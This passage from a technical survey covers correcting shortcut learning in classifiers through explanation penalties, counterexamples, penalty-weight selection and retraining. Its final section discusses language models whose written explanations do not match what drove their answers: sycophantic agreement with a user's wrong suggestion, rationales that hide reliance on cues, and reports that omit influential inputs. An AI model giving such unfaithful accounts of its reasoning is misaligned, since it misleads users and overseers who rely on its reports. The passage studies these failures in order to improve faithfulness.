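This happens because independent noise averages out. One noisy copy has a variance of 1, ten times the true feature's, so the model gives it little weight. The average of a hundred noisy copies has a variance of 1/100, a tenth of the true feature's, so the model correctly relies on it more. The colour pattern in the harder Decoy MNIST fills half the image, and each of its pixels indicates the label, so a network can average over them in the same way.

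Increasing the noise would help, but with a hundred copies, bringing the true feature's weight back to 10/11 would take a variance of 100. Such inputs may look nothing like real ones. A gradient penalty has the same effect here without changing the inputs. In a linear model with squared error, noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2 \sum w_{\text{copy}}^2$ to the average loss. The gradient of the output with respect to each feature is that feature's weight, so penalizing the squared gradients of the copies adds $\lambda \sum w_{\text{copy}}^2$. Combining noise of variance 1 with a penalty of $\lambda = 99$ also brings the true feature's weight back to 10/11.

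Worst-case noise can push all hundred copies in the same direction, so it doesn't average out and the calculation doesn't apply directly. Heo and colleagues argue that it still weakens because the most harmful change is harder to find when there are more pixels to change.

In deep networks, the gradient penalty and interval bounds also fail differently. Heo and colleagues measured gradients on the training images of the harder Decoy MNIST. With the gradient penalty, the typical gradient in the colour pattern was tiny (0.0023) but still 26% of the gradient in the digit, because the penalty had shrunk both. With interval bounds, it was only 5% of the digit's gradient but much larger in absolute terms (6.7). Combining the methods made the colour pattern's gradient small in both absolute and relative terms. Adding noise also tests the model away from the training images. Heo and colleagues prove,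 for a simple family of models, that a gradient penalty needs strong smoothing to have much effect there.

### The four VisFIS objectives

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, train models that answer questions about pictures, using both altered inputs and losses on attributions. These models receive a picture as a list of regions, each described by a vector of numbers. Human annotations mark each region as important or unimportant. To hide a region, the program sets every number in its vector to −1.

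In the table, $x_e$ is the picture with only the important regions visible, $x_u$ is the picture with only the unimportant regions visible, $e$ is the human annotation, and $\tilde{e}$ is the model's attribution.

| Objective | Acts on | Loss | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Inputs | $\text{CE}(f(x_e), y)$ | Answer correctly from the important regions alone |
| Uncertainty | Inputs | $\text{KL}(\text{uniform}, f(x_u))$ | Give all answers equal probability without them |
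| Invariance | Attributions | $\lVert \tilde{e}_u \rVert_1$ | Give unimportant regions an attribution of zero |
| Alignment | Attributions | $-\cos(e, \tilde{e})$ | Match the human annotation |

CE is the cross-entropy, and $\tilde{e}_u$ is the part of the attribution that falls on unimportant regions. The paper omits the minus sign from the alignment loss, but it is necessary when minimising the loss. The full objective adds all four terms to the prediction loss, each with its own weight.

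Ying and colleagues also applied invariance to inputs, by adding random unimportant regions to $x_e$ and penalising any change in the prediction. On computer-generated scenes whose common answers differ between training and test, this lowered accuracy on the shifted test set from 36.8% to 35.9%, while the attribution version raised it to 38.9%. Altering inputs is therefore not always the better way to use the same annotation.

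On the same test set, uncertainty alone gave 38.3%, sufficiency 40.9%, alignment 41.6%, and all four objectives together 43.8%. Hiding random regions instead of the unimportant ones gave 39.1%, so more than half of the gain from sufficiency did not depend on the annotations. Using all four objectives helped a stronger, pretrained model much less, raising it from 73.8% to 74.8%.

### What the model can learn from the edits

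Editing an input leaves visible traces, and a model can learn to respond to them. When the VisFIS model was trained with the uncertainty objective alone, its accuracy on inputs that showed only the important regions fell from 48.8% to 10.8%. The model had probably learned to give uncertain predictions whenever many regions were hidden, even if the ones it needed were still visible. Adding the sufficiency objective raised this accuracy to 77.8%, because the model then also had to answer correctly with regions hidden.

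Blanking out a shortcut carries a similar risk. Suppose every counterexample shows an X-ray with a black box over the hospital tag, while the original X-rays stay in the training data. A network can fit both sets by using the tag when it is visible and the lungs when it isn't, and it would then keep using the tag on new patients. Replacing the tag with one from the other hospital is safer, because the edited image looks like an ordinary X-ray and relying on the tag gives the wrong answer.

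An edit can also make the label wrong. If a mask around a skin patch overlaps the edge of the lesion, randomising the masked area may destroy the evidence of cancer while the copy keeps the label "malignant". Training on that copy teaches the model to predict "malignant" without that evidence.

Tao and Shokri (2025) argue in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that removing a known shortcut from the data before training is simpler and works better than a penalty. Rieger and colleagues' work on skin images gives this some support, since deleting the training images with patches worked almost as well as penalising the model's reliance on them. But deletion needs enough examples without the shortcut.

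Tao and Shokri's own method uses masks of relevant regions to black out the rest of each image, then computes the network's internal features for the masked image. It then trains an extra layer to make the features of the full image more like those of the masked one. This step alternates with ordinary training and changes only the extra layer, so the two losses don't pull the same weights in opposite directions.

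They tested this on simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones. After training on 50 drawings with their method, networks classified bare triangles and circles with 77.2% accuracy, compared with 58.7% for ordinary training without explanations and 61.6% with a gradient penalty. With 1,000 drawings, the gap between their method and ordinary training shrank to 7 points (91.6% against 84.6%).

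Tao and Shokri estimate that their method needs between a third and a tenth as many images. They quote prices of 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for a box, so an image with both costs four times as much as one with only a label. If annotators draw a box on every image, the method saves money only when it needs less than a quarter as many images.

### Cues that cannot be cut out

Some shortcuts aren't confined to one part of an image. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 1,507 microscope images of follicles, the structures in an ovary that contain egg cells. The task is to tell early "primordial" follicles from "growing" ones, which have extra layers of cells around the egg. Growing follicles are usually bigger, and a rule based only on size would correctly classify 82% of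 the images. A mask can't mark size as irrelevant, because the pixels that show the size also show the cells.

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced a method in which a person judges an edit instead of drawing a mask. For each training image, a diffusion model (an image generator that builds pictures by gradually removing noise) searches for a similar image that the classifier puts in the other class. The person, called the teacher, compares the two images. If the edit added or removed the relevant cells, the classifier responded to the right feature. If the edit only made the follicle bigger, the classifier relied on size, and the program adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. The added image is a counterexample like CAIPI's, but nobody had to know about the shortcut beforehand. Experts judge each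 pair by clicking a button on a web page.

Bender and colleagues measured the average accuracy over four groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut. On the follicles, the new method raised it from 65.9% to 83.9%. The best alternative, which penalises gradients along a direction inside the network, reached 79.8%. On tissue images from several hospitals, where the shortcut was the hospital, the new method raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, but the alternative reached 81.3%.

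Most of these experiments used an artificial teacher, a second network trained on data without the planted shortcut. A developer who had such data could train the model on it directly. Bender and colleagues point out that the competing methods received perfect information about which images contained the shortcut, but their own teacher had a similar advantage. They tested a human teacher only on artificial images of squares, where human feedback did help. When the teacher answered at random, the model did no better than guessing.

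The results also depend heavily on the generator. When Bender and colleagues tried three older generators on the hospital images, one left accuracy at 55.3% and the other two lowered it to 48.4% and 50.8%. A generator that makes invisible changes or fails to flip the prediction gives the teacher nothing useful to judge.

The generator that worked best was also slow, producing one edited image about every 50 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, avoid the search by editing an image's embedding, the list of numbers with which a large pretrained model such as CLIP represents it. They first approximate the classifier with a linear one, which scores an embedding $z$ as $w \cdot z$. To change the image along one direction $v$, they compute

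$$z' = z - \frac{2\, w \cdot z}{w \cdot v}\, v$$

This reverses the sign of the score, since $w \cdot z' = -w \cdot z$. A diffusion model then turns $z'$ back into an image. If the classifier hardly uses the direction, $w \cdot v$ is close to zero and the step becomes very large, which can produce an embedding unlike that of any real image. Bender and Morik suspect that some of their edits produce embeddings their decoder can't handle.

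The method makes about 12 edited faces per second. It also needs fewer human judgements than the earlier method, because a person can judge all the edits along one direction together. With 10 directions, 3 classifiers and 100 edits for each pair of direction and classifier, the earlier method would need 3,000 judgements and the new one 10.

Bender and Morik tested the faster method on classifiers that recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. In the training data, hair colour almost always went with gender. For a network trained from scratch, average accuracy over the four groups rose from 74.3% to 78.3%, slightly below the 79.1% of the slower method. For a linear classifier on top of CLIP, it rose from 55.0% to 72.3%, while deleting the shortcut's direction from the embedding gave 66.8%. For the first network, 42% of the edits flipped the prediction through a real change in the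 image, compared with 92% for the slower generator. The faster method's speed makes up for much of this, because the program can generate many more edits and keep the useful ones.

Editing tabular data doesn't require an image generator, because each feature has its own column. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) searches during training for changes that would flip a prediction, and lets the user mark features that nobody can change, such as a loan applicant's age. In the paper's loan example, the trained classifier depends less on age. The main aim is to give rejected applicants advice they can follow, but marking a column this way could also make a model rely less on a feature that an expert considers irrelevant.

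## Setting the penalty weight and retraining in rounds

Every method that corrects a model through an explanation loss has a penalty weight, unlike training on counterexamples. The standard way of choosing such a setting fails when the data contain a shortcut.

### Why validation accuracy picks the wrong weight

Developers normally train a model at several settings and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out validation data. These data usually come from the same source as the training data, so the shortcut works on them too. A model that relies on the shortcut tends to score higher than one that doesn't. Choosing the penalty weight λ by validation accuracy therefore favours values near zero.

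Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to detect breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals. In the 800 training and 200 validation images, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. The network scored 99.0% on the validation images and 55.3% on test images in which each class was split evenly between the hospitals.

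Someone who knows where each image came from can instead average the accuracy over the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. But two of the combinations had only two validation images each, so a single image moved the average by 12.5 points. The network's average on the validation images was 75.0%, still 20 points too high. On synthetic images, one method scored higher with error-prone labels from a clustering program (86.8%) than with correct labels for the shortcut (79.6%). Delzer and Bender think such reversals most likely come from choosing the settings for the corrections on so few images. With 100 images in a group, the standard error of its accuracy is at most 5 points, so it is worth collecting that many images on which the shortcut fails.

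In the six-method comparison, Friedrich and colleagues chose the λ that gave each method its highest accuracy on their shifted test set. Their results show each method at its best weight, and a developer without shifted data should expect lower accuracy.

### Matching the two losses

Ross and colleagues offer a rule that needs no shifted data: raise λ until the weighted explanation loss is about as large as the cross-entropy at the start of training. Suppose a two-class model has a cross-entropy of 0.7, roughly what it gets by giving both classes equal probability, and an unweighted explanation loss of 0.0007. Then

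$$\lambda = \frac{0.7}{0.0007} = 1{,}000$$

In their experiments, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, so any value from 100 to 10,000 would probably do here.

With λ = 1 in this example, removing all reliance on the shortcut would lower the total loss by only 0.0007. Losing the shortcut could easily raise the cross-entropy by more than that, so training would leave the model almost unchanged.

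With λ = 10,000,000, the weighted penalty starts at 7,000 and the cross-entropy is negligible by comparison. A model that gives the same output for every image has an input gradient of zero, so its penalty is zero and its total loss is only 0.69. Training can settle on such a model, and Ross and colleagues found that a model with too large a λ does no better than guessing. This failure is easy to spot because the cross-entropy stays near the logarithm of the number of classes (0.69 for two classes, 2.30 for ten).

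With the original gradient penalty, the rule can make λ far too large if the penalty is measured on an untrained model. The penalty vanishes when two classes are equally likely, so the measured value can be far too small. Measuring it after training the model normally for a short time is safer.

A penalty weight from one paper rarely suits another project. The table gives the weight, λ, that Friedrich and colleagues chose for each method from values between 0.01 and 1,000,000, and the time each method took to train for 50 epochs on one graphics processor.

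| Method | λ, digits | λ, clothing | Seconds, digits | Seconds, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | – | 96 | 95 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 10 | 100 | 492 | 489 |
| Grad-CAM penalty (RRR-G) | 1 | 1 | 291 | 284 |
| Influence functions (RBR) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,009 | 1,205 |
| Contextual decomposition (CDEP) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 451 | 445 |
| HINT | 1,000 | 0.1 | 286 | 341 |
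| Counterexamples | – | – | 178 | 179 |

The weights differ mainly because the unweighted losses differ in size. The best weight can change greatly even for a single method, as HINT's did between two datasets of the same format. The gradient penalty was the least sensitive to λ, which is a reason to try it first.

### Setting a bound instead of a weight

A developer can also decide how small the explanation loss should be and let the training program find the weight. The problem then becomes

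$$\min_\theta L_{\text{pred}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{exp}}(\theta) \le b$$

The usual way to solve this is with a Lagrange multiplier, which takes the place of λ and changes during training. After each step on the model's weights, the program updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(L_{\text{exp}} - b)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. While the explanation loss is above the bound, λ rises and the penalty gets stronger. Once the loss falls below the bound, λ shrinks and training gives relatively more weight to the prediction loss.

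In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) used this approach to train a language model on film reviews with highlighted words. To find a realistic bound, they first trained models on the explanation loss alone. They set the training bound at about 1.5 times the lowest training loss these models reached, and the validation bound at the lowest validation loss. They then considered the saved versions of each constrained model whose explanation loss was within 10% of the validation bound, and kept the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy.

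The multiplier had its own optimiser, RMSprop, with a step size of 0.05 or 0.1. Explanation losses can be tiny, and the plain update above would then barely change λ. For example, if the loss is 0.064, the bound 0.030 and the step size 0.1, λ would rise by only 0.0034. RMSprop divides each step by the recent size of the gap, so λ moves by roughly 0.1 whatever the scale of the loss.

For comparison, Ferreira and colleagues also trained models with fixed weights of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 and selected one by cross-entropy, which favours weights too small to have much effect. With attention rollout as the explanation method, the selected model had an explanation loss of 0.064 on validation data, compared with 0.032 for a model trained on that loss alone. The constrained model reached 0.033 but lost some accuracy.

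A bound is easier to interpret than a weight, but it can be impossible to meet. The multiplier then keeps growing until the penalty outweighs the prediction loss. Training can be unreliable even when the bound is attainable. With input-times-gradient, only about one run in three ended with both losses low.

The method for finding the bound needs to change for shortcut penalties. A model with constant output has a gradient penalty of zero, so training on the penalty alone would give a bound of zero. A small fraction of the uncorrected model's penalty, perhaps a hundredth, is a more sensible starting point, but it also needs testing.

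### Numerical problems

Second derivatives slow training. In the table above, the gradient penalty took about five times as long as ordinary training, and the loss based on influence functions took up to 13 times as long. The overhead depends heavily on the network and the code, so it helps to time a few batches before planning a search over λ.

ReLU units cause a subtler problem. Suppose a unit $v\max(0, wt + c)$ responds to a hospital tag $t$. While the unit is on, the gradient of its output with respect to the tag is $vw$, and a penalty on the square of that gradient pushes $v$ and $w$ towards zero. Lowering $c$ far enough would also remove the gradient by switching the unit off, but the penalty doesn't push $c$ down because $vw$ doesn't depend on it. If the unit is off for every training image, the penalty is zero, even though a brighter tag might switch the unit on. Softplus, a smooth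 approximation of ReLU, avoids the sudden switch, but replacing the units in a trained network changes its outputs slightly.

Large weights can also cause exploding gradients, where a single update is so large that it ruins the model. Friedrich and colleagues saw training runs collapse to random guessing, most often with influence functions, HINT and CDEP. They capped the explanation loss for both influence functions and the Grad-CAM penalty.

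If the code caps the loss by replacing any value above the cap with a constant, the batches with the worst explanations get no correction, because the derivative of a constant is zero. Limiting the length of the gradient instead keeps its direction, and a lower learning rate also helps.

Finally, a model can lower a penalty on raw gradients by shrinking all of them. Suppose the gradients on the lung and on the hospital tag are both 1. Dividing both by 10 cuts the squared penalty on the tag from 1 to 0.01, but the tag still matters as much as the lung. For input gradients, the cross-entropy partly prevents this, because flatter outputs make correct predictions less confident, which raises the loss.

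When the penalty applies to gradients at an internal layer, the explanation loss can drop without any change in the model's predictions, and the cross-entropy does not prevent this. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying the weights and biases that feed the layer by 10 and dividing the weights after it by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. The gradients with respect to that layer fall to a tenth, and the squared penalty falls to a hundredth.

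Normalising the attributions, for instance by dividing each by their total, prevents this. The division becomes unstable when the total is near zero, so the code should add a small constant to the total. Some normalisations also exaggerate small differences. Ferreira and colleagues, following earlier work, multiplied attention weights by 100 and passed them through a softmax, a function that turns numbers into shares that add up to 1. If a model divides its attention 52% to 48% between two words, the explanation loss uses shares of 98% and 2%. A very small shift in attention can therefore nearly satisfy the loss.

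### Switching the penalty on after training

Friedrich and colleagues trained models normally on the decoy images for 50 epochs before turning on the corrections. Test accuracy then recovered with four of the six methods, but not with CDEP or the loss based on influence functions.

With the gradient penalty, the explanation loss jumped and accuracy fell sharply before recovering. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that better settings would avoid the drop, and report that training was difficult whenever the two losses were far apart.

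A weight that suits an untrained model can be much too large for a trained one. Suppose that after 50 epochs the cross-entropy in the earlier example has fallen to 0.007, while the penalty has grown to 0.07 because the model now depends on the shortcut. The matching rule then gives λ = 0.1. Keeping the old value of 1,000 would make the weighted penalty 70, or 10,000 times the cross-entropy.

The two methods that failed also had by far the largest weights in the table. They may have failed more because of the choice of λ than because a trained model can't be corrected, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. A developer who adds a penalty late should measure both losses again and raise λ gradually.

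### Refitting and fine-tuning

One round of correction is often not enough, because people notice new faults after correcting the most obvious one. For each new round, the developer can retrain the model from scratch or fine-tune the current one.

Refitting from scratch discards the old weights but keeps all the data and every stored correction, so later rounds don't erase earlier corrections. It requires a full training run each time, which may be too expensive for a large pretrained model. A new random start also changes some predictions unrelated to the correction, so a hospital would have to check the whole model again.

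Fine-tuning continues from the current weights, so it is faster than retraining from scratch and keeps most of what the model has learned. But training only on newly corrected examples can lower accuracy on everything else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, mixing old examples into the new training batches.

Each new round also needs to replay the earlier corrections. Suppose the first round penalises a skin-cancer classifier for using sticking plasters, and the second penalises it for using ruler marks. If the second round includes only the ruler masks, the loss no longer discourages the use of plasters. Plasters still predict the label in the training data, so the cross-entropy can push the model back towards them. Replaying the old images without their masks would make this worse by training the model on the plaster shortcut again.

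Random batches may contain too few old corrections to protect them, so reserving places for annotated images in every batch helps, as Ross and colleagues did on their small colour images. This also changes the strength of the penalty, so λ would need adjusting at the same time. With 50 annotated images among 20,000, a random batch of 256 contains 0.64 of them on average, and reserving 16 places would raise the average penalty 25-fold.

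Counterexamples are simpler to carry from one round to the next, because they are ordinary training examples and can stay in the dataset. When Delzer and Bender tested the method in which a teacher judges generated edits, they fine-tuned only the network's last layer on the enlarged dataset, for up to 20 epochs. To decide when to stop, they used the share of edits that flipped the model's prediction and also, according to the teacher, changed the true class. This share rises as the model and the teacher come to agree, and nobody has to label the shortcut to calculate it. They ran only one round, because generating the edits was slow and they expected later rounds to add little.

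### Correcting the last layer or an internal direction

A developer can limit forgetting by freezing most of the network. The simplest version retrains only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each combination of label and shortcut. It assumes that the network already detects the right features but gives them too little weight.

In Delzer and Bender's tests, this raised average accuracy over the four groups from 72.5% to 82.7% on images of ovarian follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images. On a synthetic task with 32 balanced images, it rose only from 51.1% to 52.1%. Two likely reasons are that the set was small and that its images came from the original training data, which the network already classified correctly, leaving little error to learn from. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that held-out images would probably have worked better.

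Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, instead penalise a direction inside the network. People, or a semi-automatic tool, label whether each image contains the shortcut, and nobody has to draw a mask. For each image $x$, let $a(x)$ be the activations (the outputs of a chosen layer) and let $q$ be 1 if the shortcut is present and 0 if not. With $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{q}$ as averages, the direction is

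$$h = \sum_x (a(x) - \bar{a})(q - \bar{q})$$

This points from the average activations without the shortcut towards the average with it. The explanation loss then measures how much the output would change if the activations moved slightly along $h$:

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \left(\nabla_a \tilde{f}(a(x)) \cdot h\right)^2$$

Here $\tilde{f}$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer. A more common way to find a direction is to train a linear classifier to separate images with the shortcut from images without it, but the direction that best separates two groups need not point from one to the other. Dreyer and colleagues added artificial shortcuts to images and measured how the activations changed in a VGG-16 network. The formula's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change, while directions from linear classifiers and regressions stayed below 0.6.

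The layers up to and including the chosen one have to stay frozen. Otherwise the network could represent the shortcut along a different direction, and the penalty on $h$ would no longer apply to it. Freezing also prevents the rescaling described above, since the activations can't grow to compensate for smaller gradients.

VGG-16 networks had these accuracies after ten epochs of fine-tuning. The first figure in each pair is for clean test images, and the second is for images that contain the shortcut.

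| Task and shortcut | No correction | Input-gradient penalty | Internal-direction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, brighter X-ray | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Skin lesions, message hidden in pixel values | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| ImageNet photographs, timestamp | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| Hair colour, visible collar | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

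The first two shortcuts cover the whole image, so a mask for them marks every pixel, including those the model needs, and the input-gradient penalty is unlikely to work. The internal direction can separate brightness from the shape of the bones even though both occupy the same pixels. It also adds about 20% to training time for this network, compared with 73% for the input-gradient penalty.

The frozen layers don't change, but the later layers can lose useful information if the shortcut's direction overlaps with one the task needs. With another network, EfficientNet, accuracy on clean skin images fell from 84.2% to 78.7%. An older method, which deletes the component along $h$ from the activations without retraining, reduced clean accuracy to 19.7% on the same network and images. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) attributes similar damage on artificial bird images to a strong overlap between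 shortcut and class directions.

Restricting the correction to one class can prevent some of this damage. In the ImageNet test, the timestamp was a shortcut for "tench", a kind of fish, but similar digits are legitimate evidence for "digital clock". Penalising the direction only in the score for "tench" preserved accuracy on the clock class and others like it.

Delzer and Bender retested the internal-direction penalty in nine settings with very few images that broke the shortcut. The penalty was the best method in two settings, and training on generated edits was best in six. One of the two used the tissue images described above, but the penalty gave no improvement on tissue images when the hospital predicted the diagnosis less evenly across the two classes. The penalty is a good choice when a mask can't isolate the shortcut and there are enough labelled images to estimate the direction and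 choose λ.

### A procedure for one round

1. Collect images on which the shortcut fails, about 100 per group if possible, or make some by editing. Use half to choose settings and keep the rest for the final test.
2. Measure the cross-entropy and the unweighted explanation loss on a few batches, using the model you are about to train. Their ratio is the first guess for λ.
3. Run short trials at a tenth of that value, at the value itself and at ten times it. Reject any run in which the explanation loss barely moves or the cross-entropy settles at the level of guessing.
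4. Choose among the remaining runs by accuracy on the images from step 1. If there are none, keep the first guess, even if a smaller λ gives higher ordinary validation accuracy.
5. Fine-tune with old data in the mix, and reserve places in every batch for corrections from all earlier rounds, with their masks.
6. Change or remove each shortcut corrected so far, including those from earlier rounds, and check how much the predictions move. If an old shortcut has come back, increase its share of the replay or refit from scratch with every stored correction.

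## Correcting explanations that language models write

Attribution methods compute an explanation from how a model's output responds to its input, so a loss on the attribution usually has to change that response. A language model can also explain its answer in words, for example "The record mentions a shadow on the lung". This explanation is another output of the model, so training can change it without changing what the answer depends on.

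### The loss on a corrected explanation

The basic objective is still the prediction loss plus λ times an explanation loss, but the explanation loss now acts on a corrected explanation $e$, a text of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words):

$$L = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(e_t \mid x, y, e_{<t})$$

The second term is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the correction, given the input, the answer and the earlier tokens. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) used a similar sum to train small models on explanations extracted from a larger one. The small models learned to output the label when the input had one prefix and the explanation when it had another, so they could answer without writing an explanation.

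A model can lower the second term without changing its answers. In an invented example, a language model reads a patient record that mentions a lung shadow $a$ and a hospital name $t$. It scores pneumonia with the same formula as the X-ray classifier in the gradient-penalty example, $s = 0.2a + 2t$, so it relies mostly on the hospital. It then writes "because of the" followed by either "hospital" or "shadow", and a separate weight $b$ sets the probability of each word. A radiologist corrects "hospital" to "shadow", and training raises $b$ from −2.2 to 2.2.

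| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of pneumonia | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same, with the hospital name deleted | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Probability of writing "shadow" | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Loss on the explanation | 2.3 | 0.1 |

The explanation loss is now close to zero, but the model relies on the hospital as much as before. The derivative of this loss with respect to the hospital's weight is zero, whereas with the gradient penalty it was 3.71.

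A real language model uses most of the same weights to produce its answers and its explanations, so training on explanations can change the answers too. But nothing in the loss pushes the model to rely less on the shortcut when it answers.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer can depend on this text, but it doesn't have to. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) argues that if correct answers often follow invalid steps, the steps are weak evidence of how the model reached the answer.

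### Correcting the report or correcting the behaviour

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds "I think it's Sydney". The model answers "Sydney" and explains that the federal parliament sits there. Without the user's remark, it would have answered "Canberra". There are two different things to fix:

- Correcting the report means training the model to write that it gave this answer because the user suggested it. The answer stays wrong, but the user learns where it came from.
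- Correcting the behaviour means training the model to answer "Canberra" whatever the user suggests.

Training on corrected explanations can make things worse if it changes only the explanations. For example, if an annotator writes a sample explanation based purely on geography, the model trained on it will still follow wrong suggestions, but its explanations will hide this more convincingly.

The two aims also need different labels. An annotator who knows the task can say in advance that a user's guess shouldn't decide the answer. But nobody can tell from reading an explanation whether the guess did decide it, so someone has to remove the guess and run the model again. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that labels of this second kind depend on the particular model and can change as it trains.

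Researchers initially hoped that explanations would improve models' behaviour. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, reviewed studies that trained models to write explanations as well as answers, and found that none had improved task performance. They proposed retrieving old explanations and giving them to the model as extra input. This raised accuracy from below 65% to above 95% on an artificial number-counting task, but brought no significant gain on three real datasets. Even on the artificial task, the explanations failed to make the model prefer the right cue over a perfect shortcut, a wrong cue that agreed with the right one throughout the training data.

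Later results on accuracy are more encouraging. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) improved diagnostic accuracy by fine-tuning on reasoning taken from clinical case reports. In *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025), a model trained to rate texts did worse when its training data did not include reasoning. Neither result shows that the written reasoning describes what the model relies on.

### Whether reports follow a changing model

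Labels for a report come from the model before training. If training changes the model's answers, those labels go out of date, and the model might learn to describe how it used to answer. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens.

They mainly used Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. For each input, they recorded its answer with and without a cue, such as a hint. They then trained it to answer a question about itself: if the cue were removed, how would the answer change? The training loss was

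$$L = -\log p_\theta(e \mid q) + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question about the cue and $e$ is the correct report. The second term penalises the model for moving its answers away from those of the original model, $p_0$. In this formula, λ multiplies that penalty, not the explanation loss.

After training, Guo and colleagues ran the model with and without the cue and compared its reports with its old and new behaviour. The last column of the table covers only the cases where the old and new behaviour differed.

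| Task | Cue | Examples | Report matched the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | A suggested answer | 14,042 | 79% |
| Judging people's conduct in Reddit stories | An instruction that frames the story | 24,966 | 82% |
| Refusing or complying with requests | A description of the user's role | 25,810 | 63% |

On the exam questions, the reports matched the new behaviour 88% of the time and the old behaviour 78.5% of the time, even though every training label described the old behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without training, the original model scored only 14% to 18% on the three tasks, even with worked examples in the prompt.

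One possible explanation is that the new behaviour was easier to predict. To test this, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on reports about the new model. This copy matched the new model's behaviour only 78.5% of the time, so the new model had some advantage in describing itself.

The regularisation was essential. With λ = 0, the reports matched the old behaviour better than the new, and agreement with the original model's answers fell to about 54%, mostly because the answers given with the hint changed. With λ = 1, agreement stayed at about 86%. Training on explanations alone therefore changed the behaviour a great deal, but not in a direction anyone had chosen. A weight as small as 0.005 was enough for the coupling to appear.

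Guo and colleagues suggest that most of the labels must continue to describe the model accurately as it trains. They tested this by relabelling the data at every training step so that a set share of the labels matched the model's current behaviour. The coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were correct and collapsed at 60%.

That threshold doesn't always hold. The researchers also took all the labels from another model, Llama-3.1-8B, and only 53% of them agreed with the original Qwen model's behaviour. The trained model still described itself better than it described either original model, although its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. The relabelling experiment also used a higher learning rate, because wrong labels did little damage at the normal rate. In another test, raising the learning rate widened the gap between self-description and description of the old model,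 even though the behaviour drifted further. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this result counts against their explanation.

For developers, the most useful result is that the model could also report on behaviour that the labels never covered. The researchers added nonsense exam questions with arbitrary correct answers to the training data, and trained the model on the answers but not on reports about them. Its reports were right 90.5% of the time on these questions and 79.8% of the time on nonsense questions it had never seen. The researchers also added ordinary training data, including warm, empathetic conversations that make models more likely to agree with users. In all four combinations they tried, the reports changed along with the behaviour. Developers could therefore use such reports as an inexpensive warning that later training has made a model more deferential.

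One practical limit is that each model learned to report on only one kind of cue. The method also needs a model whose answers sometimes change when the cue is removed. Safety training makes refusals so stable that role descriptions extremely rarely caused them, and the model never learned to report the cases where they did. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer resources because it trains only a small set of added weights, the coupling appeared only when that set was fairly large.

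This study corrects the model's explanations to match its behaviour. By design, the regulariser keeps the model close to its original answers, including those it gives only because a user hinted at them.

### Naming the information an answer depended on

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to put the report where users will see it. Their method, CREDIT, has four steps:

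1. The model answers a question that comes with some extra information, such as a user's suggestion, and ends with a line naming the information it relied on, or "none".
2. The program removes the information and asks the question four more times. If the original answer matched the suggestion but at most one of the four new answers does, the suggestion was influential. If the original answer didn't match it, or at least three of the new ones do, it was not. The program discards the remaining cases.
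3. The program rewrites the last line to agree with this label and leaves the model's reasoning and answer as they were.
4. The model trains on the result for one epoch, using LoRA.

The training questions came with user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results or another AI's answers. No person labelled anything.

Zhou and colleagues first tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions with user suggestions. The models' balanced accuracy at naming the suggestion when it was influential, and leaving it out when it was not, ranged from 0.50, the same as guessing, to 0.66. Claude Opus 5.5 named the suggestion in 10% of the cases where it was influential. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of such cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it was not influential.

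The table gives balanced accuracy for three open models on a test set of 105 questions, each asked with a right and a wrong suggestion. The last two columns cover only answers that agree with the suggestion.

| Model | Untrained | CREDIT | Untrained, agreeing answers | CREDIT, agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
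| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

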